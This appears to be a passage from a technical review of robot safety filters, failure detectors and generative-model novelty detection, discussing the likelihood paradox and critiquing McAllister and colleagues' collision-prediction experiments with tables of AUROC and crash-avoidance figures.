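SAFE and Hide-and-Seek can raise an alarm, but something else has to decide what the robot does next. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, build error monitoring into a latent safety filter, the type of system that UNISafe extends. UNISafe becomes cautious when the networks in its ensemble disagree. Cao and Bansal instead compare the world model's prediction with what the robot observes a moment later. At each step, their filter works as follows:

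1. Encode the new observation as a latent state z_t and measure its distance from the state that the world model predicted, e_t = ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖.
2. Add this error to the record of earlier errors, and use the record to choose a radius q.
3. Predict the latent state that would follow the proposed action.
4. Take all latent states within distance q of the prediction. This is the uncertainty set, and it represents what might really happen, given how wrong the model has been.
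5. Search the set for the state with the lowest safety value V.
6. Allow the action if this worst value is above a threshold. Otherwise, use the fallback action.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the predicted state has a value of 0.5. While the world model is accurate, the set is small and its lowest value might be 0.4, so the action goes ahead. After a run of large errors, the set is larger and might include a state with a value of 0.05, so the fallback takes over. If no dangerous state is nearby, the action goes ahead even when the set is large. Cao and Bansal used the 0.15 threshold in simulation, but the other values are invented.

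The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a form of conformal prediction that keeps adjusting while the robot works. The filter uses the radius that a proportion 1 − α_t of past errors fall within, and updates α_t after each step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss_t).

Here α is the desired proportion of misses, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and miss_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 if it didn't. Cao and Bansal set α to 0.2 and λ to 0.05. A miss then lowers α_t by 0.04, which would, for example, move the radius from the 80th to the 84th percentile of past errors. A step without a miss raises α_t by 0.01. The adjustments cancel out when one step in five is a miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches the desired 20% even if conditions change.

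Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because a very large set would include latent states that no real scene could produce. They calculate the cap from earlier runs, and the filter uses it at the start of a run, when it has few errors to learn from. With the cap, the guarantee again assumes that new runs resemble the earlier ones. The guarantee covers only how often the error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails.

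To show why observed errors matter, they trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone that made the car 1.5 times as fast. The prediction error rose sharply as the car entered the zone, and the filter steered it away from an obstacle. With the other filters, the car crashed. UNISafe's ensemble disagreement stayed below its threshold until the collision and was no higher inside the zone than outside it.

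Another filter, ACoFi, adjusts its threshold when the safety value function's estimates don't match its later ones. It failed because the value function had learned from the same mistaken world model, so its estimates looked consistent while the danger grew.

### Fewer failures or fewer stalls

The comparison with UNISafe is less one-sided on a harder task, in which a simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Cao and Bansal created errors in the world model by changing the length of its time steps or giving it old images. Under these conditions, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or a filter that did not adapt.

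UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but it often left the task unfinished because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and switching to its fallback until the arm stalled. Seo and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in their own tests, where UNISafe led to fewer dropped blocks but more timeouts. The new filter also left more runs unfinished under these conditions, partly because the arm's normal policy had never learned to resume after an interruption. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished run does less harm than a failure, because the robot can still continue. By that reasoning, UNISafe might be the better choice where a toppled vase would do serious harm.

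In the hardware test, a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed runs through each of four filters in each of three conditions, 480 runs in total. In familiar conditions, every filter rescued a significant number of the failed runs. When the recorded actions suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many, but the other two rescued few.

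The difference was largest when the world model received images ten steps late, where the new filter rescued twice as many runs as the next best method. Old images look normal, which may be why UNISafe responded so weakly. But a replay follows a fixed sequence of actions, so UNISafe could not stall as it had in simulation.

The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second. A more serious limitation is that Cao and Bansal tested only disturbances that affected movement or timing, and no harmless change in appearance, such as a black ceiling. If the encoder handles the new ceiling badly, the gap between predicted and observed states could grow even though the robot is driving safely. The Dream Diffusion Policy uses nearly the same gap to measure novelty.

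### Where the examples of failure come from

SAFE and Hide-and-Seek need failed runs, so they face the first view's objection that nobody can collect every kind of failure. Gu and colleagues collected 30 failures and 30 successes for each of 13 tasks on a real arm, which is manageable when the arm often drops things. Park and colleagues' real robot failed in more than a third of its runs without any interference, and each run needed only one label. Collecting failures this way isn't practical for a car, because it would have to crash 30 times in every building.

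The detectors recognised failures in tasks for which they had no examples, which partly answers the objection. But they still learned from the same type of robot doing broadly similar work. Gu and colleagues say it is unclear how well such detectors transfer to other robots or from simulation to reality.

Farid and colleagues' monitor needs no labelled failures, only a cost that the robot can measure. Cao and Bansal's error signal needs no labels either, but their safety value function does. For the tomato task, that function learned from 150 failed runs.

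*EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) monitors how the policy chooses its actions. The policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action step by step, guided by a learned energy function. The monitor measures how far the energy's changes over these steps depart from the pattern in successful demonstrations. If the departure stays above a threshold for several decisions in a row, the robot calls an expert. The expert's recovery then becomes training data, so the robot collects new examples in the situations where it most needs them.

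### Whether the alarm comes in time

Some failure detectors react late. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2, a general-purpose AI model, watch recordings of failed runs and mark when each run went irreversibly wrong. Four researchers checked a sample of these marks and agreed with 91% of them. In three of four settings, the more accurate version of SAFE raised its alarm after this point on average, in the worst case by 27% of the run's length. Park and colleagues attribute the delay to the way SAFE adds up scores, which makes the total highest near the end.

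Hide-and-Seek's alarms came before the marked moment on average, by 2% to 8% of the run. So failure detection doesn't have to be late, although these averages leave out the failures that a detector missed.

The objection that an error signal can appear only after an error has begun is harder to answer. This matters little if the error comes well before the harm. In the slippery-car example, the predictions went wrong before the car reached the obstacle, and a drone that passes too close to a pole gets a warning without crashing.

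A robot can also score actions before carrying them out. Park and colleagues sampled several actions from π0 at each decision and chose the one with the lowest failure score, which raised π0's success rate from 83.4% to 87.4%. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs, which would also make the check happen earlier. But the robot then has to rely on another prediction, which may be about an unfamiliar scene.

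The traffic cone is the worst case because if a collision predictor mistakes it for open floor, the error won't show until the car hits the cone. Cao and Bansal's filter would react earlier only if the cone changed the latent state in a way the world model had not predicted. If the encoder leaves the cone out, the cone will be missing from both the predicted and the observed state, and the gap between them will stay small. A separate distance sensor, one of the additional sources of information that Sinha and colleagues recommend, could still detect the cone in time.

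## Can a generative model tell which images are unfamiliar?

The simplest way to use a generative model as a novelty alarm is to flag images whose negative log-likelihood (NLL) exceeds a threshold, meaning that the model assigns them low density. Christopher Bishop proposed this for neural networks in 1994. A predictor has little training data in low-density regions, so the alarm should flag images where its predictions are unreliable.

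### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and found that it can fail completely. They trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, then scored images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers.

Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow turns an image x into a noise vector z of the same size through a series of reversible steps, so it can calculate the likelihood exactly:

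log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|.

The second term measures how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around x. The table shows the average NLL in bits per dimension, which is the NLL in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values.

| Glow trained on | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
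| FashionMNIST pictures of clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap in the first row is about 3,300 bits per image. An alarm for high NLL would flag the photographs before the house numbers. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so the gap wasn't caused by a few odd images. The same thing happened with a VAE and with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the earlier ones. It happened throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows made almost no difference.

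The failure goes only one way, since a Glow model trained on house numbers does give photographs a lower likelihood. Under the CIFAR-10 model, images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the smaller variance of the SVHN images. The two collections have similar average images, so they approximated the log-likelihood around a shared average x₀:

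E_SVHN[log p(x)] − E_CIFAR[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)}.

Each Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how the pixels vary. The ∇² term is the curvature of the log density, which is negative around a peak. If the SVHN pixels vary less than the CIFAR-10 pixels, the difference in covariance is negative too, and the product is positive. For a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights the model has learned. The researchers say SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. When they moved the pixel values of both collections towards mid-grey, the likelihoods rose as predicted.

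The approximation is crude, and the calculation doesn't cover the ordinary Glow or the VAE. But *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) shows that the effect can occur without deep learning. Suppose the training data are single numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the model has learned that distribution perfectly. The model will assign a higher density, on average, to numbers from a narrower distribution with the same mean, because they lie closer to the peak. This suggests that a robot's model could score a frame washed out by fog, or filled by an unfamiliar blank wall, as more typical than most of its training images.

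### Why density can mislead even a perfect model

In high dimensions, the densest point can be far from where any samples fall. Take a standard normal distribution with 6,912 dimensions, one for each number in the small colour images that McAllister and colleagues used. Its log density is

log p(x) = −½‖x‖² − (6,912/2) log 2π,

which is highest at the centre. But the squared distance of a sample from the centre is the sum of 6,912 squared draws, each averaging 1. A typical sample is therefore about √6,912 ≈ 83 from the centre, where the log density is 6,912/2 = 3,456 lower. Nearly all samples fall between 81 and 85 from the centre, in a thin shell. The density is lower there, but the shell has so much more volume that it contains almost all of the probability. A low-density alarm would accept the centre more readily than any real sample, although in practice no sample ever lands there.

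Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed a typicality test, which flags unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) applied this test to a flow trained on CIFAR-10, and the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.105 to 0.790. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, it was 0.421, which is worse than guessing. The faces had likelihoods similar to those of the CIFAR-10 photographs, so a test based on likelihood could not separate them. The test also flagged familiar photographs with plain backgrounds.

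Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make a more general argument. Density depends on the coordinates used to describe an observation, and the choice of coordinates is partly arbitrary. If an invertible function f converts one description into another, the density changes according to

p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together. For example, a sensor reading between 0 and 1 might have density 1.6 in the lower half of its range and 0.4 in the upper half. If an engineer rescales the readings, stretching the lower half to four times its length and shrinking the upper half to a quarter, the densities become 0.4 and 1.6. The lower half still contains 80% of the readings, and no information has been lost, but a low-density alarm would now go off there instead of in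 the upper half.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can give every point almost any chosen density. It only has to stretch one coordinate, at each point in proportion to the old density divided by the desired one. Another change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Knowing that the data follow a standard normal distribution therefore doesn't settle which points are anomalies. The typicality test has the same weakness, because some coordinates make the density equal everywhere.

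They also give an example with pixel colours. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would notice the white pixels. But a density test flags only the dark grey ones, because the black pixels are spread over a range of colours 1,000 times as large as the white pixels' range, which gives black and white the same density.

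In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) object that the argument assumes familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. They think it extremely plausible that no image could belong to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give SVHN's house numbers a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh had anticipated this objection, noting that even slight random noise makes every image possible. Every real camera has some noise, but if it is slight, a house number's density in ordinary pixel values might still be low enough for a perfect model to flag it. The proof shows that density can't be guaranteed to identify unfamiliar images, but it doesn't establish how often density would fail in the coordinates that cameras use.

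### Comparing two likelihoods

One repair is to divide the density by a second density, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels out. If engineers knew p_out, the distribution of the unfamiliar images, the best possible test would be the ratio of p_out to the familiar density, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They don't, so they need a stand-in for p_out. Zhang and Wischik show that many of the proposed repairs amount to different choices of stand-in. The original rule is equivalent to using a stand-in that is the same everywhere.

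Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built their stand-in by damaging the training images. They replaced randomly chosen pixels, typically 10% to 20% of them, and trained a second model on the result. The damage destroys the shapes of objects but leaves general statistics, such as how much of the image is background. The score is

log p(x) − log p_background(x),

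and a low value suggests an unfamiliar image. Background does seem to have been the problem with the clothing pictures, because the likelihood of an image was strongly correlated with its proportion of black pixels (0.85). The ratio raised the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits from 0.089 to 0.994. But Ren and colleagues chose the amount of damage with the help of other unfamiliar images, and a robot's engineers may not know which ones to use.

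### Ensembles of generative models

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, trained five generative models and scored each image by

mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x),

with both terms calculated across the models. An unfamiliar image might get a high likelihood from every model, but the models should disagree about how high, and the variance lowers the score. This gave a perfect AUROC of 1.000 for house numbers, up from 0.075 with one model. Choi and colleagues were puzzled by their own result. The score is still highest at the centre of a normal distribution, so in theory it should not help with points that are dense but untypical.

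Later tests suggest that they were right to be puzzled. Bomatter and colleagues used the same method and got 0.332 for house numbers, and Ren and colleagues got 0.221 for handwritten digits, both of which are worse than guessing.

### Local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues started from the odd fact that a model trained on photographs gives images of house numbers a high density but never generates them. Both can be true if the region around those images is dense but extremely thin, because the probability of a region is roughly its density multiplied by its volume.

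They measure thinness by the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which an image can change while staying in the region where the model concentrates its probability. Simple images tend to have fewer such directions. Suppose a model of three-dimensional data puts 98% of its probability in a flat disc and 2% in a needle, and both shapes are 100 units wide in their long directions and 1 unit wide in their short ones. The disc has two long directions and the needle has one, so the needle has a hundredth of the disc's volume. The needle is therefore about twice as dense as the disc at its centre, even though only 2% of samples come from it.

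Kamkari and colleagues estimate the dimension for a flow by calculating how far the image moves when the noise vector changes slightly in each direction, then counting the directions in which it moves more than a minimum amount, which they set using the training images. Their test flags an image if its likelihood or its dimension is low. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.063 to 0.936. Plain likelihood already works well when the training images are the simpler ones. The test kept those good results, while likelihood ratios made them much worse in the same experiments.

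These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds for each rate of false alarms, and finding those pairs requires unfamiliar images to test on. So far the method works only for flows and diffusion models, although Kamkari and colleagues expect it could be extended to VAEs.

### Two repairs from 2026

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, trace the problem to differences in entropy, or spread. For familiar images P, unfamiliar images Q and a model M,

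E_P[log M(x)] − E_Q[log M(x)] = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P).

KL measures how much two distributions differ, and H is entropy. The left side should be positive, but it can be negative if Q has much less entropy than P, even when the model fits P well. Adding noise to the unfamiliar images raises H(Q). Since nobody knows in advance which images are unfamiliar, Kim and Yoon add noise to all of them, with standard deviation

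α(1 − λ).

Here α is a constant and λ is the image's similarity to the closest training image, measured with a network pretrained on many labelled photographs. The flow then calculates the likelihood of the noisy image.

The AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.026 to 0.992. But λ alone scored 0.995 and matched or beat the full method on nine of the ten pairs of datasets. The flow did just as well when it received only the noise and no image. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the similarity network. When Kim and Yoon simulated a weaker similarity score, with an AUROC of about 0.76, adding the flow raised the AUROC to between 0.78 and 0.82. This happened only for models trained on house numbers, where plain likelihood already works.

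Bomatter and colleagues test the noise vector instead of the likelihood. If an image is familiar, a well-trained flow should turn it into numbers that look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each image gives thousands of these numbers, enough for a statistical test on a single frame. The test checks whether the numbers follow that distribution and whether neighbouring values form patterns. The centre of the shell, where every number is zero, would fail the first check.

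The table compares the repairs on models trained on CIFAR-10. Each figure is an AUROC, and the second column shows who ran the test.

| Method | Tested by | House numbers | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.105 | 0.496 |
| Likelihood ratio | Ren and colleagues | 0.930 | Not tested |
| Likelihood ratio | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.299 | 0.396 |
| Ensemble | Choi and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.997 |
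| Ensemble | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.332 | 0.450 |
| Likelihood and intrinsic dimension | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.936 | 0.655 |
| Added noise | Kim and Yoon | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| Similarity alone | Kim and Yoon | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| Test of the noise vector | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.946 | 0.671 |

The likelihood ratio and the ensemble did far worse when other researchers tested them, perhaps because they used different models. The newer methods detect house numbers well. Faces remain difficult for every method except the original ensemble and the two that use a network trained on other photographs. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats the paradox as unsolved, and its solution judges batches of images, so it is little use to a robot that must react to a single frame.

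Bomatter and colleagues altered familiar photographs in 19 ways, which is closer to a robot's problem than telling photographs from house numbers. Their test had an average AUROC of 0.85, with 0.82 for changes in brightness and 0.64 for fog. The opposite pattern would suit a robot better, since brighter light is usually harmless and fog can hide a wall. The test also tended to flag familiar images with large plain areas, so it could raise false alarms in a corridor with bare walls.

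### Using a classifier instead

Many OOD detectors rely on a classifier's internal features or its confidence instead of a generative model. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither reveals whether an input is OOD. Distance between features shows whether the classifier represents an image unusually, and low confidence shows that it does not clearly favour one of its known labels. A classifier that separates cats from dogs may label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence, because it learned only the features that distinguish the two animals.

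Researchers trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped so much that a standard distance measure had an AUROC of 0.537. Larger models learn more features, but this improves detection slowly. Even a detector trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images could not separate the two completely. The most useful features also differed from one unfamiliar dataset to another, so nobody could choose them in advance.

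A classifier can be unsure about a familiar photograph because it shows several objects, so low confidence doesn't always mean that an image is unfamiliar. Across 14 models, confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

Li and colleagues extend the argument to ensembles and other estimates of epistemic uncertainty. With unlimited familiar data, this uncertainty would shrink to zero, but unfamiliar images would still exist. In one experiment, a Bayesian classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training set grew. Generative models have a related problem, because p(x) alone doesn't give the probability that x is unfamiliar, which also depends on what unfamiliar images are like. Li and colleagues found that a density model could become better at detecting unfamiliar images when it was made to fit its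 training data less well.

### What this means for the four views

The first view depends most on a reliable test of novelty. Richter and Roy's car measures reconstruction error instead of likelihood, but reconstruction error can fail in a similar way. When Choi and colleagues gave handwritten digits to a VAE trained on clothing, the reconstructed digits were barely recognisable, yet the pixel errors were about as large as for clothing. They fixed this by weakening the KL term in training. FAIL-Detect's logpZO score flags only noise vectors that are too long, so it could miss an unfamiliar observation that maps to a short vector. UNISafe avoids the likelihood problem because it measures disagreement between predictions of the next latent state.

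On the second view, part of what Li and colleagues criticize is harmless, because a collision predictor doesn't need to know that a ceiling is unfamiliar. But its features might also leave out whatever distinguishes a traffic cone from open floor, which would be dangerous. In that case, more data from the training building would probably make the predictor even more confident about the cone.

Li and colleagues advise deciding whether a model should cope with changed images or flag them. The fourth view fits this advice because it treats only the changes that cause errors as a problem. But monitors such as SAFE can't detect a failure that isn't reflected in the model's internal features. If the useful features vary between kinds of failure, as they do between unfamiliar datasets, a monitor trained on some kinds will miss others.

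Projection, the third view, uses its generative model only to produce images, not to score them. It needs no density threshold, so the paradox doesn't directly affect it. This matters in practice because McAllister and colleagues found that the likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped on their real robot car. The finding that models generate familiar-looking images even when they give strange ones a high density is mildly encouraging for projection. But the generated images came from random noise, whereas projection starts from the latent variables the encoder produces for the strange image.

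## How many collisions are avoided for the autonomy given up?

McAllister and colleagues measured how many crashes each method prevents and how much autonomy it gives up, in two experiments with a simulated car and one with a real car. They tested four collision predictors, each with and without projection: a bootstrap ensemble, a network with concrete dropout, a network trained with Bayes by Backprop, and an ordinary network with one fixed set of weights. They also tested an alarm based only on the VAE's negative log-likelihood (NLL), as a stand-in for novelty detectors like Richter and Roy's.

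### Crashes averted against time not autonomous

The researchers ran every method on recordings of earlier drives and noted where it would have asked for help. They assumed that help always prevents the crash. For each method, they calculated the percentage of crashes it averts and the percentage of time it leaves the car autonomous.

The number of collisions avoided and the autonomy given up both depend on how cautious the method is. Predictors that estimate their own uncertainty ask for help when μ − βσ < 2 seconds, where μ is the predicted time to collision, σ is the uncertainty, and β sets the level of caution. The ordinary network has no σ when used alone, so the researchers subtracted a fixed margin from its predicted time to collision. With a margin of 1 second, it asks for help whenever it predicts a crash within 3 seconds.

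Varying β, this margin or the likelihood alarm's threshold traces a curve, with the share of time the car isn't driving autonomously on the horizontal axis and the share of crashes averted on the vertical axis. Better methods come closer to the top left corner, where the car averts every crash and hardly ever stops. A car that stopped at random would follow the diagonal, averting about half the crashes if it stopped half the time.

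### New textures and new cones in simulation

In the first experiment, the car collected data in three simulated environments and was then tested in a fourth, which had the same layout but different textures on the walls and floors. It drove at constant speed, and a controller steered it at random, up to 30 degrees either way. Each environment supplied 30,000 motions, each made up of one image and the next 16 steering actions.

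Projection improved the curve for all four predictors, including the ordinary network. The likelihood alarm did much worse than everything else. Images decoded from a single test image sometimes differed in colour and even in the type of object, but at least some kept the features needed to predict a crash.

In the second experiment, the car trained among a fixed set of objects and then drove among some similar objects and the orange and white traffic cones. Projection again improved on each predictor, but McAllister and colleagues claim this only for the settings they consider important, those that leave the car mostly autonomous. They also plotted the uncertainty along one drive in each environment, and it was low in the training environment and high in the new one when a cone was in view.

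These two results appear only as curves, without numerical values, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. The cone curve counts crashes with any object, so it doesn't show how many cones the car would have avoided. This is unfortunate because the cone experiment is the only one of the three designed around a new kind of hazard.

### A real car in a second building

In the third experiment, a radio-controlled car recorded 53,018 motions in one building for training and 29,138 in another for testing. The buildings differed in hallway width and in their floors, walls and ceilings. The table shows the percentage of crashes avoided in the second building at five levels of autonomy.

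| Method | 50% autonomous | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alarm | 23.6 | 18.2 | 13.3 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 83.2 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 56.3 |
| Bayes by Backprop with projection | 89.1 | 85.3 | 79.5 | 70.9 | 56.1 |
| Ensemble | 89.6 | 86.2 | 81.7 | 75.3 | 65.2 |
| Ensemble with projection | 91.4 | 87.8 | 83.0 | 76.6 | 64.0 |
| Concrete dropout | 82.0 | 78.5 | 74.9 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
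| Concrete dropout with projection | 88.9 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 70.9 | 56.6 |
| Ordinary network | 85.3 | 80.0 | 73.9 | 64.9 | 50.7 |
| Ordinary network with likelihood alarm | 81.3 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 35.5 | 7.6 |
| Ordinary network with projection | 87.5 | 81.8 | 76.1 | 66.8 | 50.8 |

The more autonomy the car already has, the more crashes each further increase lets through. For the plain ensemble, going from 50% to 60% autonomy lets through another 3.4% of the crashes, while going from 80% to 90% lets through another 10.1%.

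Subtracting each predictor's result without projection from its result with projection gives the gain in percentage points:

| Predictor | 50% autonomous | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | +5.9 | +5.4 | +3.0 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Ensemble | +1.8 | +1.6 | +1.3 | +1.3 | −1.2 |
| Concrete dropout | +6.9 | +6.0 | +4.2 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| Ordinary network | +2.2 | +1.8 | +2.2 | +1.9 | +0.1 |

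Projection helps most when the car is stopped half the time. At 90% autonomy, it has almost no effect on three of the predictors and makes the ensemble slightly worse. The reported results for the cones show the opposite pattern, with the clearest gain in the more autonomous settings.

The plain ensemble averts 89.6% of crashes at 50% autonomy. Adding projection allows the same result at about 55% autonomy, by interpolation, a gain of about 5 percentage points. At 80% autonomy, the gain is about 1 point.

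The choice of predictor matters more at high autonomy. Replacing the ordinary network with an ensemble raises the share of crashes avoided at 90% autonomy from 50.7% to 65.2%, a much larger gain than projection produces anywhere in the table. An engineer who could make only one of the two changes should probably choose the ensemble.

The decoded images look as the theory predicts. Floors often changed colour or lost their shine, while doors and objects stayed in place. To find out why, McAllister and colleagues drew ten samples of z for each image and plotted them with t-SNE, a technique that places similar points close together. Images from the new building mostly landed where training images were sparse, but rarely where there were none. Training had therefore covered most of these values, so the decoder could turn them into plausible corridors.

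### An alarm that does worse than chance

The likelihood alarm prevented 23.6% of crashes while stopping the car half the time. Stopping it at random equally often would have prevented about 50%. Even in the training building, where nothing was unfamiliar, the alarm prevented only 18.3%.

A score this far below chance still carries information, but in reverse, with crashes more likely when the NLL is low. If the car had stopped for the half of the images with the *lowest* NLL, it would have averted about 76% of the crashes in the new building and 82% in the training building. A likely reason is that a car about to hit a wall sees little except the wall, and generative models tend to give plain images a high likelihood, and so a low NLL. Nobody has checked this explanation on the car's images.

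The alarm was also poor at recognising the new building, because the likelihoods of images from the two buildings overlapped considerably. Any threshold that flagged most images from the new building would also flag many from the old one.

McAllister and colleagues also combined the likelihood alarm with the ordinary network's rule. They tried every pair of thresholds, kept the pairs that gave the best curve, apparently on the training data, and applied them to the new building. In the training building, the combined rule came within 0.1 points of the network alone. In the new building, it averted only 7.6% of crashes at 90% autonomy, compared with 50.7% for the network alone. The likelihood alarm alone also averted 7.6%, which suggests that it triggered nearly all of the combined rule's stops.

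This comparison is a little unfair to the first view. Every test image came from a new building, so a perfect novelty detector would flag all of them and leave the car no autonomy. Richter and Roy's car would just drive more slowly until it had learned the building, but an experiment on recordings can't include slowing down or returning to the building later.

### What changing buildings costs

At 90% autonomy, the ensemble averted 92.5% of crashes in the training building and 65.2% in the new one, and projection recovered none of that 27.3-point drop. At 50% autonomy, the ensemble averted 100% of crashes in the training building and 89.6% in the new one, and projection recovered 1.8 of the 10.4 points lost.

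The fall has other causes besides the unfamiliar images. The figures for the training building come from the same motions used to train the networks, and networks nearly always do better on their training data. Fresh recordings from that building would make a fairer comparison. The new building may also have been harder to drive in, since its hallways had different widths.

The training figures also cast doubt on the larger gains in the table. At 50% autonomy, projection raised the dropout network's result from 95.3% to 100% in the training building, where nothing was unfamiliar. That is a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 6.9 in the new building. For Bayes by Backprop, the gains were 4.5 and 5.9 points. Much of the benefit to these two predictors may therefore come from something other than handling unfamiliar images. Perhaps averaging over several decoded images gives a more useful spread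 of predictions. The ensemble and the ordinary network gained nothing in the training building at this level because they were already at 100%.

### How far to trust the numbers

McAllister and colleagues give no error bars, report no repeated training runs, and don't say how many crashes the recordings contain. If there were 500 in the new building, a result near 90% would have a standard error of about 1.3 points from chance alone. Comparing two methods on the same crashes is more precise, but retraining the networks would add further variation. Projection did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons, which is encouraging, but the comparisons aren't independent, because the five levels of autonomy are points on the same curve and all 20 comparisons use the same pair of buildings. The ensemble's gains of 1 or 2 points could be noise.

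The paper is also unclear about what the horizontal axis measures. The text describes it as the fraction of time the car asks for help. A footnote compares it to the false-positive rate, but defines that rate as FP/(FP + TP), where FP is the number of needless stops and TP is the number of stops that prevented a crash. The standard definition is FP/(FP + TN), where TN is the number of harmless moments when the car kept going.

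These quantities can be very different. Suppose 100 of 1,000 motions would end in a crash, and a method stops the car in 300 of them, including 90 of the 100. It averts 90% of the crashes and stops for help in 30% of the motions. Its 210 unnecessary stops give a standard false-positive rate of 210/900, or 23%, but the footnote's formula gives 210/300, or 70%. The formula is probably a mistake, since the column headings in the paper's tables refer to time spent autonomous.

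If the axis does measure time, the missing crash count matters more. At 90% autonomy, a predictor can stop the car in only 100 of every 1,000 motions. If 150 of those motions would otherwise end in a crash, even a perfect predictor prevents only two-thirds of the crashes. Some of the fall at 90% autonomy could therefore be due to more frequent crashes in the new building rather than worse predictions.

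The experiments don't measure calibration either, although poor calibration is one of the paper's criticisms of earlier methods. When a calibrated predictor gives a 10% chance of collision, for example, a collision follows about one time in ten. The curve can't show whether a predictor is calibrated, because if it reported half the correct standard deviation every time, doubling β would produce exactly the same curve. In practice, somebody has to choose β before the robot enters the new building, and with an overconfident predictor the robot would then stop too rarely.

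### Recordings and real driving

A recording doesn't change in response to what the robot does. In the simulated experiments, the car steered at random, so it presumably drove straight into many plain walls. A car with a sensible planner would avoid most of those walls and have fewer, less obvious crashes, and the methods might rank differently on them.

Research on self-driving cars suggests that scores on recorded data can be a poor guide to how well a system drives. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compared many driving networks' accuracy on recorded data with their driving in a simulator, and found only a weak correlation. Some networks with very low prediction error drove catastrophically badly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight newer systems. Their overall scores on recordings predicted their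 driving scores well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means an identical order). But the correlation between their collision scores on recordings and their success at driving was only 0.45. Systems that stayed safe by making little progress ranked high on recordings, then lost points in the simulator for driving slowly or running out of time.

*LaWanle* (2026) cites crash tests in which two driving models had to react to a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle. The models collided in 89% and 93% of the runs, and good performance on recordings did not carry over to such tests. These systems all choose the car's path. The methods of McAllister and colleagues only decide when to ask for help, so the gap between performance on recordings and in crash tests may be smaller for them.

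It can still be large for a monitor that only stops the car. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) simulated a car whose camera system detects pedestrians. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if the system detects the pedestrian in the car's path. A monitor also stops the car if the image loses contrast or if detections appear too suddenly to be plausible. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare.

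Judged frame by frame, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the detector's errors and needlessly rejected only 6.5% of the frames. Over whole runs, however, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the car's driving time by 80%. The results differ so much partly because a stop ended the run, so one false alarm eliminated all the driving that would have followed. A car that can resume after a stop would lose less driving time.

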